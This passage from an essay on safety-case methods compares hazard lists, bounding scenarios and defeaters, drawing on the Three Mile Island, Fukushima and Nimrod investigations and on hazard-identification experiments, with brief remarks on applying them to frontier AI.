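The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance that it is. A safety report normally provides only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound.

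Suppose a developer claims that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million, bringing the total to about 11 in a million. If the developer improved its controls until the claimed risk was 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

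A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may also be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. For an argument that depends on a complete list of an AI system's hazards, 1 in 10 seems more realistic. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

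The weakest input is P(X | not A), because nobody knows how dangerous a system is if the argument for its safety fails. If P(X | not A) in the example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would fall to 1.1 in a million. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, as one of Ord and colleagues' examples shows. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on an analysis that put the risk of one kind of planetary disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis was based partly on the survival of planets and stars despite natural particle collisions. It did not account for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a world where the Earth had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed the gap. They corrected the argument and got a lower estimate.

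Omissions can also be fatal in fields that experts understand well. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and a fisherman died.

Any safety argument might be flawed, so a single argument may be unable to meet this standard. Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments that start from the same hazard list are not independent, because a missing hazard would undermine both.

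Thomas is sceptical of such probabilities. He argues that engineers who say there is a 10% chance that a requirement is flawed are only admitting that they don't know, so their work is unfinished and they should look for the flaw. That is good advice for engineers who still have time to look, but a board that must approve or reject a system today has to act on what it knows. Even a crude estimate can stop the board from taking "1 in a million" at face value.

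A safety case based on bounding scenarios can also be unsound, for instance if a scenario fails the coverage condition, so the formula doesn't favour either approach. The choice depends on which argument is more likely to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Comparing the hazard lists of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have tags.

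Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 hazards are half of the total, so the total is 30. The general formula is the first team's count times the second team's count, divided by the overlap, or 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different hazards, so there are about five that neither team found.

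The calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found. In practice, both teams may have the same training, use the same template and remember the same famous accidents. If these similarities raise the overlap to 14, the estimate falls to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. Together the teams have found 21 different hazards, so almost none seem to be missing.

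There could still be 30 hazards. Fourteen might be obvious, so that both teams find them all. Of the other 16, the first team finds six and the second finds one that the first missed. This gives the same lists of 20 and 15 with 14 in common, but nine hazards remain unseen instead of almost none. This can happen even if the teams share no bad habits, as long as some hazards are much easier to find than others.

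The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in software and the other in passengers, they might have only five hazards in common, and the estimate would rise to 60. The count also depends on whether "the door closes on a child" and "the sensor misses a child" are treated as one hazard or two. A high estimate of unseen hazards is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is poor evidence that the list is complete. The estimate does not cover hazards that neither team could have thought of.

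Ord and colleagues recommend using two teams differently. One tries to assess the risk objectively, the other argues that the danger is real, and each then criticises the other's work. Such teams are less likely to share a blind spot. Anyone who also wants the numerical estimate should collect both teams' lists before the teams start talking.

### What a long list is good for

Hazard lists are still useful, and their most practical advantage is traceability. In STPA, analysts link every unsafe command to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. If the railway later runs longer trains that don't fit some platforms, engineers can look up each entry that assumed every door would be at the platform. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies the method to an AI agent with access to confidential code and argues that analysts can also use these links to find which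 parts of a safety case need revision when the system changes or an incident disproves an assumption.

A structured list also makes people look further than they otherwise would. An analyst who has to fill in the cell for "command comes too late" may think of a delay that would never have come up in an open discussion. Thomas says that his approach has revealed safety requirements for spacecraft, air transport and missile defence that developers had never considered in normal development. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a newer procedure that gives loss scenarios a formal structure, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them.

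Mylius adds that the record helps after an accident, because investigators who already have a diagram of the controls and a list of unsafe commands can more quickly work out what went wrong and contain the harm. Governments could also use the loss scenarios for emergency exercises. These benefits don't require a complete list, since a diagram showing who can shut the system down is useful even if nobody predicted the accident.

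A hazard list also helps those who prefer bounding scenarios, because a reviewer can check each hazard against the scenario that is supposed to cover it, as in nuclear practice.

The main drawback of systematic analysis is how much attention it takes. Thomas complains that FMEA analysts study harmless failures in as much detail as dangerous ones. Even Leveson and Thomas, leading advocates of systematic analysis, advise analysts to list only about seven to ten system-level hazards at first and add detail later, because a long list is hard to review and makes gaps harder to see. Mylius considers the objection that the process is too heavy for a fast-moving industry and could distract from the biggest risks. He answers that a developer can start with the losses it fears most and pursue only the unsafe commands that lead to them. This would save a lot of work, but the developer would be relying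 on its own judgement about which outcomes are worst, as it does when it picks bounding scenarios.

A long list can also give false comfort. If an analyst replaces "the doorway sensor fails" with separate entries for dirt, damp and vibration, the list has two more entries but may cover no additional accidents. A manager who sees 400 entries marked "resolved" may conclude that the system is safe, when the number mostly reflects how finely the analysts divided the problem and how long they worked on it. Staff may also come to feel responsible only for the hazards on the list, so that nobody takes responsibility for the others.

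### Defeaters

Some writers of safety cases therefore also keep a list of reasons why the argument might be wrong, which philosophers call *defeaters*. Some defeaters count directly against the conclusion. If a railway claims that its door never closes on passengers, a report of a passenger bruised by the door would do this. Others weaken the link between the evidence and the conclusion. The railway may have run 10,000 tests without an accident, but if it tested the door only with adults in daylight, the results don't show much about children at night. The railway could then run better tests, change the door or narrow the claim.

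Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that authors must refute or accept every recorded doubt, or defeater, helps only if people look for serious ones. Writing down 50 weak objections and refuting them all produces another long list with little value. No one can prove that a list of defeaters is complete. Ord and colleagues similarly note that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws without a further argument, which might also be flawed.

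Defeaters do have one advantage over entries in a hazard list, because people can use them to record a doubt about completeness without being able to name the missing hazard. For example, a reviewer of the train door might write that nobody on either team has ever worked on a platform. This doesn't describe an accident and wouldn't fit in an FMEA worksheet or a table of unsafe commands. But it gives the railway a reason to ask the platform staff, who would probably mention the coats.

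## What accident investigations found: Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Nimrod

Regulators licensed the nuclear plants at Three Mile Island and Fukushima based partly on bounding scenarios. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case built around a hazard list. Investigators later examined all three accidents in detail, including what people knew beforehand and what they did about it.

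### The large pipe break

The best-known design basis accident for a water-cooled reactor is a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains why engineers worried about this accident. The circuit holds water at 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tyre. If a pipe breaks, some of the water flashes to steam and blows out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat at a few percent of the normal level, and the fuel can soon melt if nothing else cools it.

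Engineers used this accident to set requirements for much of the plant's safety equipment. Emergency pumps had to replace the lost water quickly enough, and diesel generators had to run those pumps if outside power failed. The containment building had to withstand the steam. American rules adopted in 1974 also required analysts to show that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

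Analysts make such calculations pessimistic. Under the British draft principles, ONR expects them to assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment, the worst maintenance outage that the rules allow, and the worst permitted starting condition. They can't assume that ordinary equipment will help, but they must include any harm it could do. Suppose one emergency pump is enough to cool the core, and the operator may take one pump out of service for repair. The plant then needs three pumps, so that one still works if another fails during the repair.

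The large break was an appealing case to analyze because a plant able to survive it ought to survive smaller breaks as well. But American rules also specified calculations for small breaks. In a later comparison for one Westinghouse reactor design, the NRC found that the required small-break method gave much harsher results than a realistic calculation, in which the cladding never got hotter than it does during normal operation at full power. Small breaks looked easy to survive, as long as the emergency equipment was allowed to operate.

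### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to direct a more realistic study of accident risks. A 1957 study had estimated an upper limit on the damage an accident could cause so that Congress could set up an indemnity scheme, and had paid little attention to probability. Rasmussen's team of 60 people, plus consultants, took three years and spent about $4 million. The NRC, which had taken over the project, published the result, known as WASH-1400.

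The team started with events such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one, it used event trees to follow what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. It then used fault trees to estimate how often the systems would fail. For the pressurized-water plant it studied, the main results were:

| Initial event | Expected frequency | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
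| Large break (hole wider than about 6 inches) | Once in 10,000 reactor-years | 3 |
| Small break (2 to 6 inches) | Once in about 3,300 reactor-years | 6 |
| Very small break (½ to 2 inches) | Once in 1,000 reactor-years | 20 |
| Loss of outside power | Once in 5 reactor-years | 6 |

The very small breaks would cause about seven times as many core melts as the large ones. They would happen ten times as often, and about 2% of them would end in a core melt, compared with 3% of large breaks. The percentages were close because the high-pressure pumps that had to deal with very small breaks were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps used for large ones.

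The study used "transient" for any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power. In the boiling-water plant, transients dominated the risk, and pipe breaks of any size contributed little. The plant would shut down about ten times a year, and each time its cooling systems had to remove the remaining heat. The study put the chance of those systems failing at 1.6 in a million per shutdown, or about 16 in a million per year. This is more than five times the core-melt risk from large pipe breaks in the pressurized-water plant, even though each shutdown is almost routine.

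A designer who ranked accidents by the size of the hole would also have missed the main source of very large releases in the pressurized-water plant. Two valves in series separated the high-pressure reactor circuit from low-pressure emergency piping. If both failed, the low-pressure piping would burst outside the containment building, and the accident would disable the emergency pumps. The team expected this about four times in a million reactor-years. The risk arose partly because operators could not detect when one valve had failed, and the team calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut it by a factor of about 20. A designer who worked only from the large pipe break would have had little reason to consider such a test.

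Later research has made the large break look less likely. According to the NRC's *Issue 141 Large Break LOCA Consequential SGTR*, engineers have come to accept that large, high-quality pipes would leak before they broke, which gives operators a chance to notice the leak.

Rasmussen's team also used a form of bounding, but only after it had identified its accidents. It sorted roughly 1,000 core-melt sequences into groups with similar physical processes. For the pressurized-water plant, it analysed 38 cases in detail and reduced them to nine categories of release. Because some sequences might be in the wrong category, it moved 10% of each category's probability to the next larger release and 10% to the next smaller one. This allowed for small errors, but not for a sequence placed several categories from where it belonged.

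The team had judged that electrical fires were unlikely to cause a large release. Before the study was finished, a fire burned through cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The team used the actual damage to estimate that fires might cause about ten core melts per million reactor-years, or 20% of the total from all other causes. It concluded that its earlier judgement still held, because the new figure lay within the study's uncertainty. But ten per million is about three times the figure for large pipe breaks in the pressurized-water plant, so fire deserved much more analysis than it got.

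The NRC acknowledged that nobody could prove the study had considered every important accident. It thought an omission large enough to change the overall risk was unlikely, because the team had been systematic and a large release required the fuel to melt. That requirement put a physical limit on the search, and AI developers have no equivalent limit.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a crew at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was using air and water to clear a pipe clogged with resin. According to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, as described in Physics Today, some of the water leaked into an air system that controlled valves. The valves closed, which probably caused a pump to shut down. The same problem had occurred at least twice before at that reactor.

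According to the Kemeny Commission's 1979 report, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators then stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. Meanwhile, pressure rose in the reactor circuit and a relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and reactor coolant poured out.

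A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received an electrical signal to close.

The emergency pumps then came on automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure in the circuit. Normally, a high level there meant that the whole circuit was full. But the open valve was on top of the pressurizer, and as the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water into the tank. The level rose even as the reactor lost coolant. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps.

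The operators at Three Mile Island did not isolate the open valve until more than two hours after the accident began. By then the core was partly uncovered, and later inspections showed that about half of it had melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The commission expected any resulting cancers to be too few to detect.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. He asked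 the company to give customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

The Kemeny Commission found that the nuclear industry and its regulators had become preoccupied with large pipe breaks, assuming that if a plant could control those, less dramatic accidents needed little analysis. But a large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while a small break develops slowly and its outcome may depend on what people do. The commission concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

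So the pumps were adequate for the smaller accident, and an engineer who compared only pump capacity with the size of the leak would have found that the large break covered it. However, the coverage condition applies to all the controls, including the operators. A large break would have been an unmistakable emergency that left them little time to interfere, whereas the small one gave them time to act on a misleading instrument reading. Their intervention added a way for the cooling to fail that engineers would have had little reason to consider when analyzing the large break.

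The Reactor Safety Study had correctly identified small breaks as a major risk, but this did not prevent the accident. Its main discussion of human error after a pipe break covered operators failing to realign the cooling system after the first phase of emergency injection, and did not describe the crucial mistake. An entry called "small break, operator error" would not have helped either unless someone had asked what the operators would see on their instruments.

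The study had also analysed only one plant of each type, and its pressurized-water plant came from a different manufacturer. It therefore needed a separate argument that one plant could represent the others.

### Fukushima

The Reactor Safety Study covered the danger from the sea in a few lines. It stated that designers of coastal plants "must accommodate the largest waves and water levels that can be expected", so the NRC assessed the risk as negligible. That assessment depended entirely on whether the designers' expectations were right.

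The original design of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, raised the assumed height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1. On 11 March 2011, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres reached the plant. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground only 10 metres above sea level.

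The earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami then flooded most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their electricity. Several reactors also lost the batteries that powered instruments and controls. Workers had to use car batteries to read gauges and make decisions about several reactors at once. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived, and workers used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

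The plant had many backups, but a single wave could disable most of them. Analysts had long known that losing all power could melt a core. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated this for its pressurized-water plant as follows:

> 0.2 losses of outside power per year × 0.00015 chance that the backup cooling fails × 0.2 chance that outside power stays off for more than about an hour = 6 in a million per year

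In about half of those cases, the study expected power to return between one and three hours after the failure, in time for equipment that would limit the release. At Fukushima, outside power took more than a week to return. The formula is reasonable if a storm brings down a power line and a generator then happens to fail. If a tsunami destroys everything, the chance that the backups fail and the chance that power is still off an hour later are both close to 1, so such accidents are about as frequent as tsunamis high enough to flood the equipment. The study did look for shared causes, and found, for instance, that sharing a diesel generator between two reactors would leave one of them without part of its backup cooling. But it had dismissed tsunamis, the shared cause of the failures at Fukushima.

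In 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and said that the people responsible should have foreseen and prevented it. It found that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008, a TEPCO trial calculation gave a possible height of 15.7 metres, but the company treated it as hypothetical and asked for further study. The commission blamed the inaction on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also criticised official guidance under which designers did not need to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect someone to repair the power lines or the generators.

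The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the Fukushima accident stressed that people in Japan widely assumed nuclear plants were too safe for an accident on this scale. TEPCO had not systematically reassessed the plant's vulnerability to natural hazards over its lifetime. The agency also criticised the limited scope of the plant's probabilistic studies and found that operators had not prepared for several reactors to lose power and cooling at once.

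Fukushima's bounding scenario was therefore set too low, since a plant that could withstand a 6.1-metre wave could not necessarily withstand a 15-metre one. A different bounding scenario could still have helped. If regulators had required plants to prepare for losing all electricity for several days, whatever the cause, TEPCO would have needed portable generators and other ways to cool the reactors. These could have helped even if nobody had predicted the tsunami, as long as the company stored them out of reach of the water.

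A hazard list alone would not have kept TEPCO safe. The company knew about tsunamis, and its own staff had calculated that one could be high enough to flood the site. This hazard was closer to the water heater's drain, which was known but unresolved, than to the forgotten *Legionella*.

### Nimrod

Nimrod XV230 caught fire on a routine mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the physical cause was leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe and ignited.

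The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was finished about 18 months before the fire.

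The Nimrod safety case listed the aircraft's hazards, but when BAE Systems delivered its work, it had left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. An open hazard still needed work to show that it was under control, while an unclassified one had no risk rating. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added together.

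The Nimrod hazard list included fire in the compartment where investigators believe this one started, but the safety case treated such a fire as improbable, and the project team accepted the risk as tolerable. The review describes this as a serious mistake, because fuel could leak close to a very hot pipe. The main failure was in assessing the hazard, since the list already gave the team a reason to inspect the compartment.

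Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The review also found that BAE Systems rushed the work and made many errors of fact and analysis, and that the project team and QinetiQ failed to check it properly.

Thirty years without such a fire was some evidence of safety, but the aircraft had changed during that time. Engineers had added a cooling system that kept the pipe hot for longer. They later added equipment for refuelling in the air, which created another way for fuel to escape, so the two hazards had existed together for only part of the thirty years.

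*The Nimrod Review* also blames the wider organisation. In 1998, a team reviewing the aircraft's airworthiness warned of low staffing, declining experience and "perceived overstretch". In the following years, the Ministry of Defence's logistics branch was under pressure to cut its costs by 20% over five years. The review argues that financial targets and constant reorganisation distracted people from safety.

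A long list was particularly vulnerable to this pressure. Someone with time and technical knowledge had to investigate each entry, and anyone who thought the aircraft was safe could postpone the work without expecting harm. A short set of bounding scenarios might have concentrated attention on fire near a fuel tank. But the same people would have chosen the scenarios and judged whether the controls were adequate, and they could have dismissed the fire just as easily.

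### What nuclear practice became

After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators gave probabilistic analysis a much larger role. They still used design basis accidents, but no longer relied on them to reveal all the important risks. In 1988, the NRC also began requiring American plants to withstand a loss of all AC power for a specified time, whatever the cause. Fukushima then led regulators to pay more attention to extreme natural hazards and to accidents that affect several reactors at once. The British regulator, for example, revised its Safety Assessment Principles.

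For high-hazard plants, the 2026 consultation edition supplements design basis and probabilistic analysis with severe accident analysis, which covers rare accidents that exceed or defeat the planned protections.

In the draft, listing the initiating faults still comes before grouping them. ONR wants the search for faults to be "systematic, auditable, and comprehensive", and to cover equipment faults, natural hazards and human errors in every operating state, including maintenance. A table called a fault schedule then links each fault to its frequency, possible consequences and protections.

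ONR's principles are in most cases guidance rather than law, and an operator may use another method if it can show that the result is equally safe. Listing hazards before choosing scenarios matters less than the quality of the list, because an operator could write a weak list to justify scenarios it had already chosen.

Older reactor designs sometimes needed a longer list of faults to meet British expectations. In the *UK ABWR Fault Studies Step 2 Assessment*, an early assessment of a Japanese boiling-water reactor, the regulator ONR recorded a commitment to extend the list. According to EDF Energy, designers of another reactor began in the 1970s with categories based on expected frequency and some hypothetical bounding events. In 1979 the French manufacturer Framatome set out a method for defining the list of initiating events and claimed that the result was exhaustive, but later designers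 still added to the fault schedule.

For Britain's planned waste repository, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority grouped faults by the functional requirement they place on the design. This is close to choosing one scenario for each demand on the controls.

Several of ONR's other expectations address the failures at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. If a safety case relies on people to act during an accident, those people must have enough time, adequate information, suitable procedures and training. At Three Mile Island, though, the operators cut back the pumps, which the safety case did not rely on them to do. The requirement to include human errors in the fault search is therefore at least as important, because it gives analysts a reason to look for harmful actions as well as failures to take helpful ones.

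For natural hazards, analysts must look beyond the design basis and find the level at which the plant would lose its safety functions. They also look for a "cliff edge", where a slightly worse hazard would cause far more damage. Fukushima had one near the 10-metre ground level. A slightly lower wave could still damage pumps by the shore, but a higher one could flood the generators for several reactors. Engineers can find such a threshold from the plant's layout without predicting the next tsunami, and then move a generator uphill or make its room watertight.

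Probabilistic analysis is another check on the choice of bounding scenarios. ONR expects operators to identify and explain any class of accident that contributes about a tenth or more of the overall risk. Applying this test to core melts in the Reactor Safety Study would have identified very small breaks, which accounted for 20 of roughly 50 core melts per million reactor-years, or 40%. Large breaks, the most familiar accident, accounted for only 6%.

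These checks still depend on judgement. Operators must use other methods to justify the risk from faults too rare for design basis analysis, but the estimated frequency of a very rare event can be little more than an informed guess. TEPCO underestimated the largest credible tsunami, and an error in that estimate would do the most harm.

### What three accidents can show

One accident is enough to disprove a claim of coverage. Three Mile Island showed that emergency equipment built for a large break did not guarantee safety in a smaller one. But accidents are much weaker evidence of how often bounding fails, because people investigate plants that melt down far more thoroughly than plants where the same method prevents an accident. This comparison also includes only cases where something went badly wrong.

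There is also some evidence that bounding works. By 1975, commercial and military power reactors had operated for almost 2,000 reactor-years without a nuclear accident that affected the public, according to the NRC. That record doesn't prove that bounding worked, since good pipes and careful operators also prevent accidents. Three Mile Island offers more direct evidence. A large pipe break was the wrong accident to prepare the operators for, but it was very useful for designing the containment building. Engineers had made the building strong enough to withstand such a break, and it also contained most of the radioactive material from the partly melted core.

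The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, and all three of its reactors shut down safely. Its designers had also relied on an assumed maximum wave, but they had chosen a much safer height for the main site, nearly 15 metres above sea level. The contrast between the two plants is mainly evidence about how much margin a bounding scenario needs.

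The Reactor Safety Study's record is mixed. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 200 years among 100 reactors. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than four years after publication. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been below 2%, since fewer than 100 American reactors were operating. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it suggests the estimate was too optimistic. But the study also predicted that a typical core melt would cause few or no deaths outside the plant, and Three Mile Island was consistent with this.

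The investigations found that someone had recorded a warning before each accident. Dunn had described the danger of shutting off emergency cooling, TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could flood its plant, and the Nimrod's hazard list included a fire in the compartment where one later occurred. On this evidence, a rule forcing someone with authority to resolve known hazards would have helped more than a better method for discovering them.

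However, hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is. Investigators search the files for anything that resembles the accident, and in a large organisation they will often find something. Suppose engineers write 500 memos raising serious concerns, and one describes a hazard that later causes a disaster. After the accident, that memo looks like an obvious warning, but beforehand managers had to pick it out from 499 others. To know how useful such warnings are, a researcher would also need to know how many of the other concerns were equally well argued and came to nothing, and accident reports rarely include this information.

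## Experiments on how people and methods find hazards

Experimenters can give several people or teams the same task and compare their answers. This makes it easier to see how much a method helps someone who doesn't know where the danger is, whereas accident investigators already know the outcome. Some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments about a car that won't start and a plant that stores ammonia.

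### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a list of possible failures is incomplete. Their fault trees sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches, with more specific causes under each. The full tree they showed to experienced mechanics had seven branches: low battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

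The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Removing branches from the diagram doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the second group should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems".

As an invented example, suppose the first group attributes 40 of the 100 cases to the three branches and 5 to "all other problems". The second group, which doesn't see those branches, should then put 45 under "all other problems". The mechanics in the experiment made only about half of the necessary increase, so here they would put 25 cases there and spread the other 20 over the branches they could see. The visible faults would then look more common than they are. People who weren't mechanics made a much larger error.

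Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. A hazard list can therefore mislead readers even if every entry is correct, because how the analyst divides the entries affects how much weight readers give each danger.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compared three explanations for why people underestimate the missing causes. Causes that aren't on the page may not come to mind. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, so they file a missing cause under a visible heading. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To separate these explanations, the researchers varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, asked people to come up with causes and observed how people sorted them. The researchers concluded that failing to think of missing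 causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories add to it.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

Like the second group of mechanics, a reviewer who receives a safety case with three bounding scenarios will probably overestimate how much of the danger those scenarios account for, even if the document reminds her that others exist. Experience should reduce the error, but nobody has seen frontier AI systems fail as often as a mechanic has seen cars fail. A long list would leave out less, but the same bias would apply to whatever it left out.

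The car experiment gives only limited support for this. The mechanics divided up a fixed number of failures, while a safety reviewer has to judge how many failures there will be. The mechanics also estimated how much was missing without trying to find it, so a reviewer told to search for missing scenarios might do better. Finally, comparing the groups with each other doesn't show how often each fault really occurs. Mechanics who saw the full tree may have overestimated vandalism just because it had its own branch.

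### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the European ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams of professional analysts from six countries analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The store was a real industrial site that received ammonia, a toxic gas, by ship, truck and pipeline. It kept the ammonia liquid by cooling it in one 15,000-tonne tank and pressurising it in ten 100-tonne tanks.

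The teams got the same documents, visited the site once and could ask its staff questions. Each team listed the hazards in its own way, chose which accidents to quantify, and estimated how often they would happen and how far the gas would spread. An earlier European exercise had found large differences between experts but could not explain them, so this time the organisers compared the results after every stage.

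One participant, the French institute INERIS, published its own account. According to Hourtolou (2002), in *ASSURANCE*, four teams reasoned mainly from causes to consequences; one of them used HAZOP and another used structured "what-if" questioning. One team worked backwards from leaks using fault trees, and two relied on checklists.

The teams also started from different categories. The fault-tree team looked for seven general causes of a leak: excessive pressure, insufficient pressure, corrosion, erosion, external impact, heat and vibration. One of the checklist teams also had separate entries for operating errors, flooding and sabotage. An analyst using the fault tree could still reach an operating error by asking what might raise the pressure, but nothing on the list would prompt her to think of it. Hourtolou notes that the fault-tree approach saves time but depends on experts having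 chosen the right categories and leak locations.

### Where the lists came apart

For the refrigerated tank and the ship terminal, Hourtolou compares the accidents each team selected for calculation. Only two of the 17 scenarios appear in all seven selections, and both are pipe breaks. Five teams included a break or disconnection of the arm that unloads liquid ammonia from ships. Two included a burst heat exchanger in the cooling circuit.

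Most of these differences came from how teams shortened their lists. One team dropped every accident whose effects would stay inside the site. Another dropped leaks below 4 kilograms per second, along with any accident expected less than once in a billion years. A third added a severity score to a frequency score and dropped everything with a total below three. Hourtolou concludes that these rules explain the differences better than the choice of hazard-listing method.

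The teams also used probability labels inconsistently. One team called an accident expected once in 100,000 to 10 million years "probable", while another would have called it "very improbable". A manager who received both reports might mistake this difference in wording for a disagreement about the plant.

Even so, Hourtolou reports that every team kept the most important accidents, or those that could bound the danger to people outside the site, without first asking how probable they were. The teams easily agreed on 11 common scenarios, taken from the French list. They combined the two approaches by listing hazards first and then choosing severe cases to represent them.

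Lauridsen and colleagues similarly conclude that all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, but one case fits this conclusion poorly. Only four of the seven teams selected the rupture of a ship's tank, which Lauridsen and colleagues later treat as the worst case when they calculate safety distances. The other three teams may have thought of it and then removed it. If so, their selection rules caused the omission, but the rupture would still be missing from their final analyses.

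The agreement also covers only which large releases of ammonia could harm the neighbours. Lauridsen and colleagues warn against extending it to accident prevention, because the listing methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and the measures that would prevent them. Two teams may agree that a tank could burst while only one notices the faulty valve that would cause it. The project also did not analyse human and management factors in detail, although these mattered greatly at Three Mile Island and in the Nimrod case.

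Plant staff took little part in the analysis. INERIS normally runs its method with the engineers who operate and maintain the equipment, but here three of its own engineers did the work in two days. Hourtolou calls this an important source of bias. All seven teams could therefore have missed hazards that were obvious to the people who unloaded the trucks.

### One name for several accidents

The teams' first estimates of how often accidents would happen differed by up to about four orders of magnitude. For one ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Some of the variation came from how much pipe each team considered, not from safety expertise. For another pipe, which fed the site, one team considered a 10-metre section and another considered 1,000 metres, so the second team would expect 100 times as many breaks even with the same failure rate per metre.

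The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The gap for the ten-inch pipe shrank from a factor of 20,000 to about six. Lauridsen and colleagues say that the remaining differences were mostly within one or two orders of magnitude, but their summary contains some much larger ones:

| Accident | Highest frequency estimate ÷ lowest | Shortest lethal distance | Longest lethal distance |
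|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a ten-inch pipe | 6 | 80 m | 3,466 m |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 33 | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 250 m | 4,755 m |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 248 | 65 m | 10,000 m |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 615 | 118 m | 2,300 m |
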